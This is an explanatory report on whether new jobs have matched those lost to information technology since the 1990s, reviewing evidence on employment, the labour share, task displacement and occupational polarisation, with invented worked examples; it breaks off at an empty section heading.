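# Have new jobs replaced those lost to information technology? Evidence on numbers, pay and stability since the 1990s

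## What it means for job creation to keep pace

Since the early 1990s, employers in rich countries have shifted much of their bookkeeping, filing, typing and assembly work to computers and software, while total employment in most of those countries has grown. Whether job creation has kept pace with the jobs lost to information technology involves separate questions about number, pay and stability, and the answers can differ. For example, an economy could create as many jobs as it lost, but the new ones could pay less or be less stable.

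### The fear of the 1990s and the economists' reply

Unemployment was high when the question became popular. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted 35 million unemployed people in its member countries in its *Jobs Study* (OECD, 1994), about 8.5 per cent of their labour force. A year later, Jeremy Rifkin (1995) warned in a Mother Jones article, *Will there be a job for me in the new Information Age?*, that automation could displace as many as 90 million of the 124 million jobs in the United States. He expected occupations such as secretary, bank teller, librarian and middle manager to all but disappear. The article does not explain how he arrived at the 90 million figure. Rifkin accepted that earlier machines had created more jobs than they destroyed, but according to Elon University's record of the prediction, he told the New York Times that this would not happen again.

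Laura Tyson, who then headed President Clinton's National Economic Council, answered that the car had put buggy-makers out of work but created many more jobs on assembly lines. She said new technologies would again bring products and jobs that nobody could yet foresee. Rifkin called the argument compelling but doubted it, because he expected the new products to be made in factories with almost no workers too.

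The OECD agreed with Tyson. Its economists wrote that technology both destroys and creates jobs, and that historically the extra income from new technology had outweighed the labour it displaced. Mass unemployment would follow only if people ran out of things they wanted or if something permanently held back their spending, though the economists conceded that this might happen one day. Pianta and Vivarelli made a related complaint in *Unemployment, Structural Change and Globalization*, arguing that the pessimists looked only at the jobs a machine replaces where a firm installs it and left out the jobs that appear elsewhere once goods are cheaper.

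Paul Krugman (1997), in *The Accidental Theorist*, made the point with an economy that produces only sausages and buns, always eaten together as hot dogs. For example, suppose 60 people make sausages and 60 make buns, and each makes one a day. If sausage-makers become twice as productive, the economy can produce 80 hot dogs a day instead of 60, with 40 people making sausages and 80 making buns. A third of the sausage jobs have gone, but total employment is unchanged and everyone eats more. This result assumes that people buy the extra hot dogs and that sausage-makers can become bakers.

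Economists usually sum this up as the "lump of labour" fallacy, a phrase the British economist David Schloss coined in 1891. His *Methods of Industrial Remuneration* describes a dockyard worker who made washers on a boring machine. When paid by the piece, the man made about twice as many as before and felt guilty: "I am taking away the work of another man." Schloss traced the guilt to a belief that there is a fixed amount of work, so any work one person does is lost to someone else. He thought the popular objection to machinery rested on the same mistake. By that reasoning, he argued, people should replace steam ploughs with iron ones, then iron ploughs with wooden ones, and eventually scratch the soil with their fingers.

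*What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) questions the modern version of the argument, which is that demand for labour has no ceiling because higher productivity raises what people can buy and people always want more. Labour demand rises in step with productivity only if workers keep receiving the same share of income, and since the early 2000s the labour share (the part of the value produced that goes to workers) has fallen in many industrialised countries. In the United States it fell by about six percentage points, or a tenth of its earlier level. Machines can also take over particular pieces of work completely. Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T, which ran the US telephone network, introduced mechanical switching city by city, and the number of local operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent within a decade of each changeover.

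Walker (2007), in *Why economists dislike a lump of labor*, goes further and questions whether the lump-of-labour fallacy is a genuine fallacy, because explanations of it contradict each other. He notes that writers mostly use it to argue against shorter working hours. Schloss himself, however, favoured an eight-hour day.

Pessimism about jobs is mistaken if it assumes there is a fixed amount of work for machines to use up, which is the lump-of-labour fallacy. But the lack of a fixed amount does not guarantee that new jobs will match the lost ones in number or pay, or go to the people who lost theirs.

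### Why computers took the tasks they did

To determine which jobs were at risk, economists had to examine the tasks that make up each job. A bank teller, for example, counts cash, checks signatures, answers questions and calms angry customers. A cash machine counts cash but can't calm angry customers, and it still displaces much of tellers' work. Computers mostly take over tasks rather than whole jobs, and whether a job disappears depends on how much of its work remains.

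Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, gave the standard account of which tasks computers take over first. They began with the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions punched onto cards. Like the loom, a computer works on symbols and carries out stored instructions quickly and exactly, so it can do any task that someone can spell out completely as rules. They called such tasks "routine", whether or not the work is dull or easy. Bookkeeping is routine in this sense, and so is fitting a windscreen on an assembly line. Driving through city traffic is not, because drivers cannot state the rules they follow, a difficulty the paper illustrates with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "We can know more than we can tell."

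In the nineteenth century, by contrast, new office technology created a large demand for clerks, because people had to process information by hand. Computers also raised the demand for information processing, but machines could now do the work.

The formal model is short. Output is

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

where L_R is routine labour, C is computer capital, L_N is non-routine labour, and β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much non-routine work matters. Routine labour and computers appear as a sum because either can do the same work. That ties the wage for routine work to the price of computing, and when the price falls the wage falls with it. Non-routine work multiplies the sum, so cheap computing makes it more valuable: a lawyer with a fast and thorough search tool is worth more per hour. Workers near the margin then move from routine to non-routine tasks, and computers supply all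 the extra routine input.

The model assumes that every worker supplies one unit of labour whatever happens to wages, so nobody becomes unemployed or stops looking for work. It can predict what kind of work people will do, but not whether the number of jobs will fall.

The three economists combined US Department of Labor examiners' ratings of more than 12,000 occupations with census and survey counts of who worked in each occupation. They scaled each measure so that its 1960 average was 50. The table shows how much each measure changed from 1970 to 1998 because the share of people in each occupation changed.

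| Type of task | Change in average score, 1970–1998 |
|---|---|
| Non-routine, dealing with and managing people | +11.5 |
| Non-routine, analytic | +6.8 |
| Routine, mental | −8.7 |
| Routine, manual | −4.3 |

Both routine measures had been rising in the 1960s, before computers spread. Industries that relied more on routine tasks in 1960 also adopted computers faster. If an industry's routine share was ten percentage points higher in 1960, its computer use at work tended to be about 13 percentage points higher by 1997. This supports the theory, although routine share accounted for only a tenth of the variation in computer adoption between industries.

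The account also reflects the technology of its time. Autor, Levy and Murnane listed reading a scrawled cheque as a task computers could not do, and noted that pattern-recognition software was still in development and had until then played little part in the computer revolution. Their distinction between what computers can and cannot do holds for machines that need a programmer to write down their rules.

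### Three questions in one invented office

Suppose new software removes 100 clerk jobs that paid $40,000 a year, while the economy adds 60 programming jobs at $80,000 and 50 care jobs at $25,000.

| Jobs | Number | Annual pay | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks (lost) | 100 | $40,000 | $4.00 million |
| Programmers (new) | 60 | $80,000 | $4.80 million |
| Care workers (new) | 50 | $25,000 | $1.25 million |
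| All new jobs | 110 | $55,000 on average | $6.05 million |

Did the number of jobs hold up? Yes, with ten to spare.

Whether job creation has kept pace also depends on total pay and the quality of the jobs. The wage bill, which is employment multiplied by average pay, rose by about half, and average pay in the affected jobs went from $40,000 to $55,000. But none of the new jobs pays $55,000. Compared with what the clerks earned, some pay twice as much and the others pay well under it. The number of jobs and the wage bill can even move in opposite directions. If all 110 new jobs had been in care, employment would still have risen by ten, but the wage bill would have fallen by 31 per cent.

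The same table is consistent with very different outcomes for the clerks. In one case, 60 of the 100 clerks retrain as programmers and gain $40,000 a year each, while the other 40 become care workers and lose $15,000 each, more than a third of their pay. In another, new graduates take all the programming jobs, 50 clerks go into care and 50 find no work. Every clerk is then worse off, and together they lose $2.75 million a year. Job counts and average wages are the same in both cases, so only records that follow the same people over time can show which one happened.

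Much of the disagreement about technology and work comes from using evidence on one of these questions to answer another. The OECD, which mostly kept these questions separate, expected technology to destroy low-paid jobs and create better-paid ones. It warned that people who lost their jobs and could not take up the new ones tended to stay unemployed for a long time. Its prediction about pay was only partly right. The routine jobs that disappeared were mostly middle-paid, while employment grew faster in low-paid and high-paid work, a pattern economists call job polarisation.

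### Measuring pay, stability and turnover

In this report, pay means earnings from work, adjusted for inflation in comparisons across years. Some studies record hourly pay and others weekly or annual earnings. If a former clerk's new job has the same hourly rate but half the hours, she earns half as much, but hourly figures show no change. The figures also often leave out employer pensions and health cover. Rifkin worried in 1995 that firms were hiring temporary staff to avoid paying for such benefits, and wage figures would not show this. Average pay also moves when the mix of jobs changes. If a firm dismisses its lowest-paid staff, its average pay goes up even though nobody has had a rise.

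Stability is harder to measure, and researchers use three main indicators. Job tenure is how long a worker has been with their current employer. The displacement rate is the share of workers who lose a job because their employer closed or shrank, or abolished their position. The non-standard work share is the share of people in temporary, agency, on-call, freelance or platform work. These indicators need not move together, so an economy can have long average tenure while a growing minority of people work on short contracts.

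Net job figures hide how many jobs are lost. Around one job in ten disappeared each year in the countries the OECD studied, and employers created a similar number of new ones. If an economy with a million jobs loses 100,000 in a year and gains 101,000, the statistics show a net gain of 1,000, even though some of the people who lost their jobs will have taken a pay cut or left the labour force. Gross losses, however, can overstate the effect of computers, because firms close and shrink for many reasons and most of the turnover may have nothing to do with computers. An occupation can also shrink without dismissals if employers stop replacing people who retire, in which case the loss falls on young people who would once have been hired.

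### Causes that resemble technology

Even a perfect count of lost clerk jobs would not show that software removed them, because several other changes in the same decades could each have produced similar data.

Trade is the most obvious other cause of job losses, since imports from low-wage countries can also close factories. The OECD judged in 1994 that such imports, at about 1.5 per cent of its members' spending, were too small to explain much unemployment, but Chinese exports grew greatly after that. Geography helps to separate the effects of trade from those of automation. Jaimovich and Siu (2017) point out in *How automation and other forms of IT affect the middle class* that the American places most exposed to Chinese imports made furniture, toys and clothes, whereas the places with the most routine work included big cities with many offices.

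The effect of offshoring, where a firm moves part of its work abroad, is harder to separate from that of technology, because routine work is often easy to send away. But office clerks do routine work that is hard to move, and engineers do non-routine work that is easy to move. Goos, Manning and Salomons used that difference to compare the two explanations across 16 European countries between 1993 and 2010. Jaimovich and Siu report that in this study, employment grew more slowly the more routine an occupation was, while the ease of moving it abroad made almost no difference. A comparison of the United States with Mexico also suggests that offshoring was not the main cause. The same occupations mostly grew or shrank together in both countries, whereas those shrinking in the United States should have grown in Mexico if the jobs had simply moved there.

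Unions and minimum wages affect pay directly. When unions weaken, wages can become more unequal even if nobody's tasks change. A minimum wage can affect whether workers lose pay or lose jobs. The OECD thought that the United States and Europe had suffered from the same failure to adapt. In its view, the result was badly paid work in America and unemployment in Europe, where wage floors and job protection ruled out many low-wage jobs. If that is right, a study of American employment and a study of European wages could each find little harm from the same technology.

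As more people finish university and more women build careers, the supply of workers changes, and the mix of jobs would shift towards professional work even without computers. Autor, Levy and Murnane found that the move away from routine tasks was as strong within groups of the same sex or schooling as between them, so neither trend can be the main explanation.

The hardest problem is separating the effect of technology from the effect of recessions. Jaimovich and Siu found that 88 per cent of the fall in routine employment per head in the United States came within a year of a recession. Those jobs came back in recoveries before the late 1980s, but not in later ones. One reading is that employers put off replacing staff with software until a slump forces them to. Removing the effect of recessions from the data may therefore remove much of the effect of technology too, but leaving it in may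 mean attributing to computers job losses caused by a collapse in demand.

Jaimovich and Siu say economists are unanimous that technology is the main cause of the decline in routine work. They also knew of no study that had estimated how many of the lost jobs were due to automation and how many to globalisation.

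## What national accounts show about jobs lost and gained

### Employment and turnover since 1990

In November 2026 about 163.6 million Americans had a job and 4.0 per cent of the labour force was unemployed, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Employment was nearly a third higher than the 124 million Rifkin gave in his 1995 warning.

The population has grown too, so the share of adults in work is a better guide than the total. *Employment to Population Ratio for the United States* (2026), from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives World Bank figures of 60.6 per cent for 1991 and 63.5 per cent for 2000. The Bureau's measure, which differs slightly, stood at 59.3 per cent in November 2026. Ageing may explain some of this apparent decline, because the share falls as more people retire. Economists therefore often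 use the rate for people aged 25 to 54, few of whom are students or pensioners. FRED's *Employment-Population Ratio* (2025) puts that rate at 80.5 per cent in February 2025. GuruFocus' *Employment Population Ratio* (2025), which republishes the Bureau's data, gives a record of 81.9 per cent and a median of 75.3 per cent. People of that age were almost as likely to have a job as at any time on record, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting net loss of work.

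Meanwhile, turnover has slowed. The job reallocation rate adds the jobs that employers create at new and growing workplaces to those they cut at closing and shrinking ones, as a share of all jobs. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 15.7 per cent in the third quarter of 1992. In the last quarter of 2019 gains were 6.2 per cent and losses 5.5 per cent, which makes 11.7 per cent, and the Bureau notes that both rates fell in steps after recessions. More recently, private employers cut 7.6 million jobs and created 7.5 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026). (These quarterly rates are not comparable with the OECD's figure of about one job in ten a year. A shop that cuts five jobs in January and adds five in June appears in the quarterly losses and gains, but may not appear in the annual ones at all.)

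The rate of job losses fell, but it should have risen if computers had been closing workplaces faster and faster. However, the fall has several causes that have little to do with computers. According to *Labor Market Fluidity and Economic Performance*, it occurred across states, industries and age groups, and the likely reasons include an ageing workforce, older businesses and government policies that discourage turnover. Young firms grow and shrink more than old ones, and *Synthesizing Micro and Macro Evidence on the US Economy*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, attributes about 30 per cent of the fall to the shift towards older firms.

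The turnover figures also miss changes inside a workplace. If an insurer dismisses ten clerks and hires ten programmers in the same building in the same quarter, the statistics show no jobs lost or created. Turnover can therefore be slow even when there is a lot of automation, and studying that automation requires other evidence.

### How automation changes the wage bill

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, looked for the effect of automation in the national accounts. They began with an identity:

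Wage bill = value added × labour share

Value added is what an industry sells minus what it buys from other firms, and the labour share is the part of value added that goes to workers. Automation lowers costs and raises output, which increases the demand for people in the tasks that remain (the productivity effect). It also moves tasks from people to machines or software, which lowers the labour share (the displacement effect). New tasks that people do better than machines raise output and also raise the labour share (the reinstatement effect). For example, NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* (2019) notes that the internet probably reduced the demand for corporate librarians but created work for web designers and search engine optimisers.

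Suppose an industry has value added of $100 million and pays 60 per cent of it to workers. Automation then reduces the labour share to 54 per cent. The effect on the wage bill depends on how much output rises:

| Case | Value added | Labour share | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | $100m | 60% | $60.0m |
| Automation with a small gain in output | $105m | 54% | $56.7m |
| Automation with a large gain in output | $120m | 54% | $64.8m |
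| Small gain, followed by new tasks | $108m | 58% | $62.6m |

Value added has to rise by about 11 per cent before workers as a group are as well off as before. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore argue that "brilliant" technologies are less of a threat to employment and wages than "so-so" ones, which replace workers but barely raise productivity. Their example is automated customer service, which has replaced human staff but is considered poor by most people. Dizikes (2020), in the MIT News article *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality*, adds the supermarket self-checkout, where customers do the cashier's work unpaid.

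A firm that automates a task saves the difference between what the worker and the machine cost. If a clerk processes a form for $5 and software does it for $4.80, the firm saves 20 cents and the clerk still loses the work. If the clerk costs $10 a form, the firm saves $5.20. The same machine can therefore raise the demand for labour where wages are high and reduce it where they are low. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest this may explain why automation seems to have had better effects in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where ageing has made production workers scarce, than in the United States.

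Labour demand across an economy also depends on a composition effect, as activity moves between industries that pay workers different shares of their value added. In American agriculture, for example, the labour share fell from 33 to 17 per cent between about 1850 and 1870, as horse-drawn reapers and harvesters replaced manual work. Total demand for labour still rose. Activity moved into industry, which paid workers a larger share, and the labour share within industry itself rose from 47 per cent in 1850 to 55 per cent in 1890 as factories created new kinds of work.

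### Inferring displacement from the labour share

National accounts do not record tasks, so Acemoglu and Restrepo needed a way to infer them. Their model places an industry's tasks on a line from N − 1 to N, in order of how much better people are at them than machines. Machines do every task up to a point I and people do the rest. Automation raises I. New tasks raise N, and in the basic version they replace the tasks at the other end of the line. The labour share is then

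s_L = 1 / [1 + ((1 − Γ)/Γ) × ((R/A_K)/(W/A_L))^(1−σ)]

where

- s_L is the labour share;
- Γ is the share of tasks that people do, adjusted for how productive people and machines are at them;
- W is the wage and R is the cost of using capital, such as machines and software;
- A_L and A_K measure how productive labour and capital are across all their tasks, so W/A_L and R/A_K are the costs of labour and capital for a given amount of work;
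- σ is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily the industry can replace one task with another when its price changes.

If σ equals 1, the price term drops out and the labour share is Γ, which then equals N − I. If σ is below 1, a rise in wages slightly increases the labour share, because firms can't easily do without the tasks that have become expensive. Acemoglu and Restrepo used an earlier estimate of 0.8 for σ. At that value prices have little effect, so most changes in an industry's labour share must come from Γ.

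To estimate the change in Γ, they took the change in each industry's labour share and subtracted the part that prices should have caused:

Change in task content = % change in s_L − (1 − σ)(1 − s_L)(growth of W − growth of R − g)

The paper sets g, the growth of labour's productivity relative to capital's, at 2 per cent a year before 1987 and 1.46 per cent afterwards.

Suppose an industry has a labour share of 60 per cent. Over five years its wages rise 15 per cent more than its capital costs, and g accounts for 7.3 points of that. Multiplying the remaining 7.7 per cent by 0.2 and by 0.4 gives 0.6 per cent, so prices alone should have raised the labour share by that amount. If the labour share instead fell by 3 per cent, the unexplained change would be a fall of 3.6 per cent, and Acemoglu and Restrepo would attribute all of it to displacement. If the labour share rose by more than 0.6 per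 cent, they would attribute the excess to reinstatement.

They did this for 43 industries from 1947 to 1987 and for 61 from 1987 to 2017, using five-year averages to smooth out errors. They then added up the results, weighting each industry by its share of the national wage bill.

### Four decades of balance and three of decline

The table gives the estimates as yearly rates. The last column converts the later rates into a 30-year total.

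| | 1947–87, per year | 1987–2017, per year | 1987–2017, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage bill per head of population | +2.5% | +1.33% | +49% |
| Productivity effect | +2.4% | +1.54% | +59% |
| Displacement effect | −0.48% | −0.70% | −19% |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47% | +0.35% | +11% |
| Net change in task content | about 0 | −0.35% | −10% |

The totals are sums of the yearly rates, converted to percentages from log points (a unit for proportional changes that can be added together). Displacement of 0.7 log points a year adds up to 21 log points over 30 years, which is a fall of 19 per cent. Reinstatement offset about half of that, leaving a net loss of 10 per cent.

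That 10 per cent refers to employers' total spending on labour, not the number of jobs. In 2017 this spending was about a tenth lower than it would have been with the same output if the division of tasks between people and machines had not changed. Spending on labour per head still grew by about half over the 30 years, but it would have more than doubled at the pace of the earlier period. It hardly grew at all after 2000. The model doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from fewer jobs and how much from lower pay.

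Automation was already widespread in the four decades before 1987, but new tasks offset it almost exactly, and the labour share rose modestly in manufacturing and services. After 1987 the labour share fell considerably in manufacturing, construction and mining. The shift from manufacturing to services no longer raised the overall labour share, because the growing service industries had about the same labour share as the shrinking factories.

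However, the change in task content explains only a minority of the slowdown in wage-bill growth. Annual growth in the wage bill was 1.17 percentage points lower in the second period than in the first. A smaller productivity effect accounts for 0.86 points of that, or nearly three-quarters, and the change in task content accounts for about 0.34. Acemoglu and Restrepo measured the productivity effect as growth in GDP per head, which also rises when a larger share of the population works, so not all of the 0.86 is a slowdown in output per worker.

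They suspect that the two problems are connected. New tasks raise productivity, so creating fewer of them slows growth, and much of the recent automation may have replaced workers while raising productivity only a little. They also suggest that American tax law encourages too much automation by subsidising equipment while taxing employment, that large technology firms have directed innovation towards replacing people, and that weaker government support has reduced the long-term research that new tasks depend on. They admit they do not have complete answers, and their figures are not a test of these explanations.

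Manufacturing had the largest losses. Displacement there was about 1.1 per cent a year after 1987, or around 30 per cent in total, and the sector's wage bill shrank in absolute terms. Automation was one reason. Another was that the relative price of manufactured goods fell, even though factories kept producing more, which reduced what they could spend on labour. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that this price effect was about as important as displacement.

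### Percentages of the labour share, not of jobs

*Unpacking Skill Bias* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) gives a second set of figures, which is better known and often misread. It applies the same method to 44 industries, excluding those such as farming, mining and oil, where commodity prices move the labour share. Over the whole of 1947–87, average displacement was 17 per cent and average reinstatement was 19.6 per cent. Over the whole of 1987–2016, the figures were 16 and 10 per cent.

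Dizikes reported these as percentages "of jobs" and wrote that from 1987 new opportunities no longer matched the jobs lost to automation. But in the online appendix to *Unpacking Skill Bias*, Acemoglu and Restrepo define displacement of 0.1 as a 10 per cent fall in an industry's labour share that changes in wages and capital costs do not explain. In an industry that paid 60 per cent of its value added to workers, displacement of 16 per cent would reduce that to about 50 per cent. The industry could still be hiring if its output grew fast enough.

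The first period covers 40 years and the second 29, so they should be compared by annual rates rather than totals. Displacement fell slightly in total, from 17 to 16 per cent, but rose from 0.43 to 0.55 per cent a year. Reinstatement fell from 0.49 to 0.35 per cent a year.

Both papers show reinstatement falling behind, but by different amounts. The 2020 figures imply a net loss of about 6 per cent after 1987, compared with 10 per cent in the 2019 paper. The later paper covers fewer industries and stops a year earlier, so a good part of the estimated loss may depend on which industries are in the sample.

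### How much the residuals can bear

In these papers, Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate displacement and reinstatement from what remains of a change in the labour share after they subtract the effect of prices. Both estimates can therefore include the effects of anything else that changes the labour share.

They therefore compared the residuals with direct measures of automation. Industries that installed more robots, or that had more routine jobs in 1990, lost more task content between 1987 and 2017. So did manufacturing industries in which more firms used equipment such as computer-controlled machinery. Industries with more new tasks, as measured by four indicators including new job titles, tended to gain task content. These results support the interpretation, but each measure on its own accounts for only 8 to 18 per cent of the differences between industries. The link with routine jobs,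 the measure closest to office computing, also becomes weaker and less certain after adjusting for whether an industry is in manufacturing, while the link with robots is less affected. The evidence that the residuals capture automation is therefore stronger for factory machinery than for office software.

The split between the two effects depends on the assumption that no industry both automates and adds new tasks within the same five years. Banks could easily do both. If automation cut their labour share by 5 per cent while new digital work raised it by 3 per cent, the method would show displacement of 2 per cent and no reinstatement. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that this makes both estimates lower bounds. The net change is unaffected, but the apparent slowdown in new tasks is less certain. If industries did both at once more often after 1987, part of that slowdown may be reinstatement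 that the method subtracted from displacement in the same industries.

Market power is a more serious problem because it affects the net figure too. Suppose a firm with value added of $100 million and a wage bill of $60 million gains enough power over its customers to raise prices, and its value added rises to $105 million. The labour share has fallen from 60 to 57 per cent, although nobody's tasks have changed. The official data count the extra profit as income from capital, which makes capital look more expensive. With σ at 0.8, that apparent price rise explains only about a fifth of the fall, and the other four-fifths would be counted as displacement. Employers who gain power over their workers and hold wages down could have a similar effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo accept that either change would distort their estimates, but leave the problem for later work.

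The effects of trade can be partly separated from those of automation. Imports of finished goods from China were unrelated to the change in task content, as the model predicts, because they mostly affect how much an industry sells. Offshoring, however, removes labour-intensive tasks from an industry, as automation does, and industries that offshored more lost more task content. These were mostly not the industries that automated most, so the links between automation and task content largely remain after allowing for offshoring. But the national displacement rate of 0.7 per cent a year includes the effect of offshoring, so attributing all of it to automation overstates the effect of machines and software.

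Other objections matter less. The results hardly change with other plausible values of σ, or when the data include the self-employed. Acemoglu and Restrepo also found that general improvements in the productivity of labour and capital could explain the movements in the labour share, without any change in tasks, only if productivity had grown several times faster than it did. They cite two studies that fit their account. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin found in 2013 that the national labour share had fallen largely because of changes within industries that wages and capital costs did not explain. Autor and Salomons found in 2018 that technological improvements were associated with a falling labour share after 1980 but not before.

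Acemoglu and Restrepo later reached the same conclusion in *A Task Based Approach to Inequality* (2024), which describes the fall in the labour share as apparently related to faster automation and fewer technologies that complement people. A much stronger claim would not be justified. The national accounts are good evidence that labour's share of income fell after 1987 and that automation contributed, but they cannot show how much of the fall was due to computers.

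### Who the new tasks were for

In their 2020 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo also examined whether displacement and reinstatement changed the kind of worker that employers wanted. They compared each industry's spending on college-educated workers with its spending on workers who had only finished high school. Between 1987 and 2016, an extra 10 per cent of displacement went with a rise of about 8 per cent in spending on college-educated workers relative to spending on those with only high school. They calculate that if automation cut the cost of a task by 30 per cent, it could have produced this shift while raising productivity by as little as 0.11 per cent a year.

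The effect of new tasks seems to have reversed. Before 1987, industries with more reinstatement (the creation of new tasks for workers) shifted their spending towards less educated workers, so new tasks gave work to the kind of people whom machines had displaced. After 1987, an extra 10 per cent of reinstatement went with a 7 per cent shift towards graduates.

This last result is fragile. When Acemoglu and Restrepo also take displacement into account, the 7 per cent falls to about 5, with a margin of error that includes zero. With data that count the self-employed, the link between reinstatement and graduates is weak when σ is 0.8 but large when it is 1. The link between displacement and graduates is positive in every version. There is good evidence that automation hurt less educated workers most, but weaker evidence that the new tasks went to graduates.

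## Which occupations grew and which shrank

National accounts don't show which jobs disappeared, so researchers also count how many people work in each occupation. Most economists who have done so conclude that rich countries experienced job polarisation, in which high-paid and low-paid occupations gained shares of employment while middle-paid ones lost. Several sociologists, working with similar data, find that employment in Western Europe shifted towards better jobs, which they call upgrading. Both groups agree that factory and clerical work shrank, but they disagree about whether low-paid work grew.

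### How to measure polarisation

To test for polarisation, researchers rank occupations by their typical pay in a base year and sort them into groups, such as low-, middle- and high-paid. They compare each group's share of employment at the start and end of a period. Under polarisation, the top and bottom groups gain share and the middle loses it, so a graph of the changes is U-shaped. Under upgrading, the graph slopes upward from the lowest-paid group to the highest.

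The result can depend on the ranking and the groups. Take an invented economy with five occupations:

| Occupation | Hourly pay, start | Hourly pay, end | Years of schooling | Share of jobs, start | Share of jobs, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm workers | $8 | $10 | 9 | 12% | 4% |
| Care workers | $9 | $14 | 12 | 18% | 24% |
| Warehouse clerks | $12 | $13 | 10 | 20% | 12% |
| Office clerks | $14 | $16 | 13 | 20% | 18% |
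| Professionals | $25 | $35 | 16 | 30% | 42% |

The next table groups these occupations in four ways and gives the change in each group's share, in percentage points. Professionals are the top group in all four, and the middle group contains the remaining occupations.

| Ranking | Lowest group | Change, lowest | Change, middle | Change, top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at the start, ignoring farm workers | Care workers | +4.5 | −14.2 | +9.7 |
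| Pay at the start | Farm and care workers | −2 | −10 | +12 |
| Pay at the start | Farm workers, care workers, warehouse clerks | −10 | −2 | +12 |
| Pay at the end, or schooling | Farm workers, warehouse clerks | −16 | +4 | +12 |

Farm workers were low-paid and their jobs were disappearing, so leaving them out produces a clear U-shape, in which the lowest-paid and highest-paid occupations grow more than those in the middle. Including them removes the growth at the bottom. Moving warehouse clerks into the lowest group then changes the result to steady upgrading, in which higher-ranked occupations grow more. Ranking occupations by schooling or by pay at the end of the period also produces steady upgrading, because care workers then rank above warehouse clerks.

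An occupation's share of employment can also fall while its number of jobs rises. If total employment in this economy grew by a quarter, there would be more office clerks at the end than at the start. Changes in shares also do not show what happened to individual workers. The OECD found that attrition accounted for most of the decline in middle-skill employment, and that new workers without a degree had become less likely to start out in such jobs. Shares alone cannot show whether technology caused the change.

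### Britain and the United States

*Lousy and lovely jobs* (Goos and Manning, 2007), the best-known British study, found that the highest-paid and lowest-paid occupations had both gained shares of employment since 1975. A 2004 version ranked about 370 occupations by median pay and divided them into ten groups, each with a tenth of the 1979 workforce. Over the next two decades, the two highest-paid groups grew a lot, the lowest-paid group grew somewhat and the middle shrank. Three of the top ten occupations for growth were low-paid, including the one in first place, and care assistants added the most workers of the three. Most of the other seven were well-paid specialist jobs in finance and business services. The steepest falls were in middle-paid manufacturing jobs.

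They tested the U-shape with an equation:

Δn = β₀ + β₁w + β₂w²

where Δn is the change in the logarithm of a job's employment and w is the logarithm of its median pay at the start. If growth simply rose with pay, a straight line would fit. A U-shape requires β₁ to be negative and β₂ positive, which is what they found. The result held in two separate surveys, for men and women separately, and whether they counted workers or hours. It also held when they ranked jobs by pay at the end of the period, because the order of occupations by pay changes slowly. The choice of ranking year therefore mattered much less in Britain than in the invented economy.

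People in the same occupation can earn very different amounts, so Goos and Manning also divided each occupation's growth or decline among pay levels, according to what its workers earned in 1976. By this method, employment up to 1995 should have grown for workers below the 11th percentile of pay and above the 86th, and fallen for everyone in between. The estimated growth was 35 to 45 per cent at the top, compared with between 8 and almost 20 per cent at the 5th percentile.

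Pay in the lowest-paid jobs fell relative to pay in the middle, which fits the computer explanation poorly. If demand was shifting from middle-paid to low-paid work, it should have risen. A UK government report on the hollowing-out of the labour market suggests that the supply of workers for low-paid jobs may also have grown, through immigration, changes to benefit rules and the arrival of people who had lost middle-paid jobs. Some of the growth in low-paid work may therefore have had little to do with which tasks computers can do.

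The main early US study was Autor, Katz and Kearney (2006). According to Jaimovich and Siu, it ranked occupations by median hourly pay in the 1980 census and found that both low-paid and high-paid jobs had gained shares of employment since 1990. *The Polarization of Job Opportunities in the U.S. Labor Market* (Autor, 2010) followed 326 occupations through three periods and found a different pattern in each. Between 1979 and 1989, occupations below the median lost share and those above it gained, which is upgrading rather than polarisation. Between 1989 and 1999, the top grew fastest, the bottom grew a little and the middle shrank slightly. Between 1999 and 2007, growth was concentrated in the lowest-paid 30% of jobs, while the top 10% only held its share.

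The U-shape may also depend on the data source. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the American findings all came from the census, which is held every ten years. When the institute repeated the analysis with the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey used to calculate the unemployment rate, the U-shape did not appear in several important cases.

### Sixteen countries in Western Europe

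If computers caused polarisation, other countries that adopted them should have polarised too. Goos, Manning and Salomons (2014), in *Explaining job polarization*, examined 16 Western European countries between 1993 and 2010 and found polarisation throughout the region. They grouped 21 broad occupations by pay into the lowest four, the middle nine and the highest eight, and measured the hours worked in each.

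Autor reports that middle-paid occupations lost share of employment in all 16 European economies he covers up to 2006, while high-paid occupations gained share in 13 and low-paid occupations in 11. In the other five countries, low-paid work did not gain share, though it did better than the middle. The evidence is therefore stronger for a shrinking middle than for growth in low-paid work.

To separate technology from offshoring, Goos and colleagues gave each occupation two scores. The routine score was

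ln(routine tasks) − ln(abstract tasks) − ln(manual tasks)

so it was high for jobs with many routine tasks and few that called for problem-solving or for coordinating hand, foot and eye. The offshoring score came from trained coders, who judged how easily someone abroad could do the work. Goos and colleagues checked it against 415 news reports of European companies that had actually moved jobs, and the two matched reasonably well. But the routine and offshoring scores also had a correlation of 0.46, so many jobs that software could do were jobs that firms could send abroad, which makes it harder to divide the blame.

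In a 2011 version of the study, which covers 1993 to 2006, routine work was the most important factor and offshoring a smaller one. Within an industry, demand grew more than one percentage point a year faster for an occupation that was one standard deviation less routine than another. Changes in wage-setting, such as weaker unions, explained little. Lower prices in industries with many routine workers saved some of their jobs, but the effect was weak because a 10 per cent fall in an industry's relative price raised its sales by only about 3 per cent.

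Goos and colleagues represented technology by each occupation's routine score multiplied by a steady trend over time, not by a count of computers. Their estimate of technology's effect would therefore include anything else that gradually reduced demand for routine work and that the offshoring score missed.

### The case for upgrading

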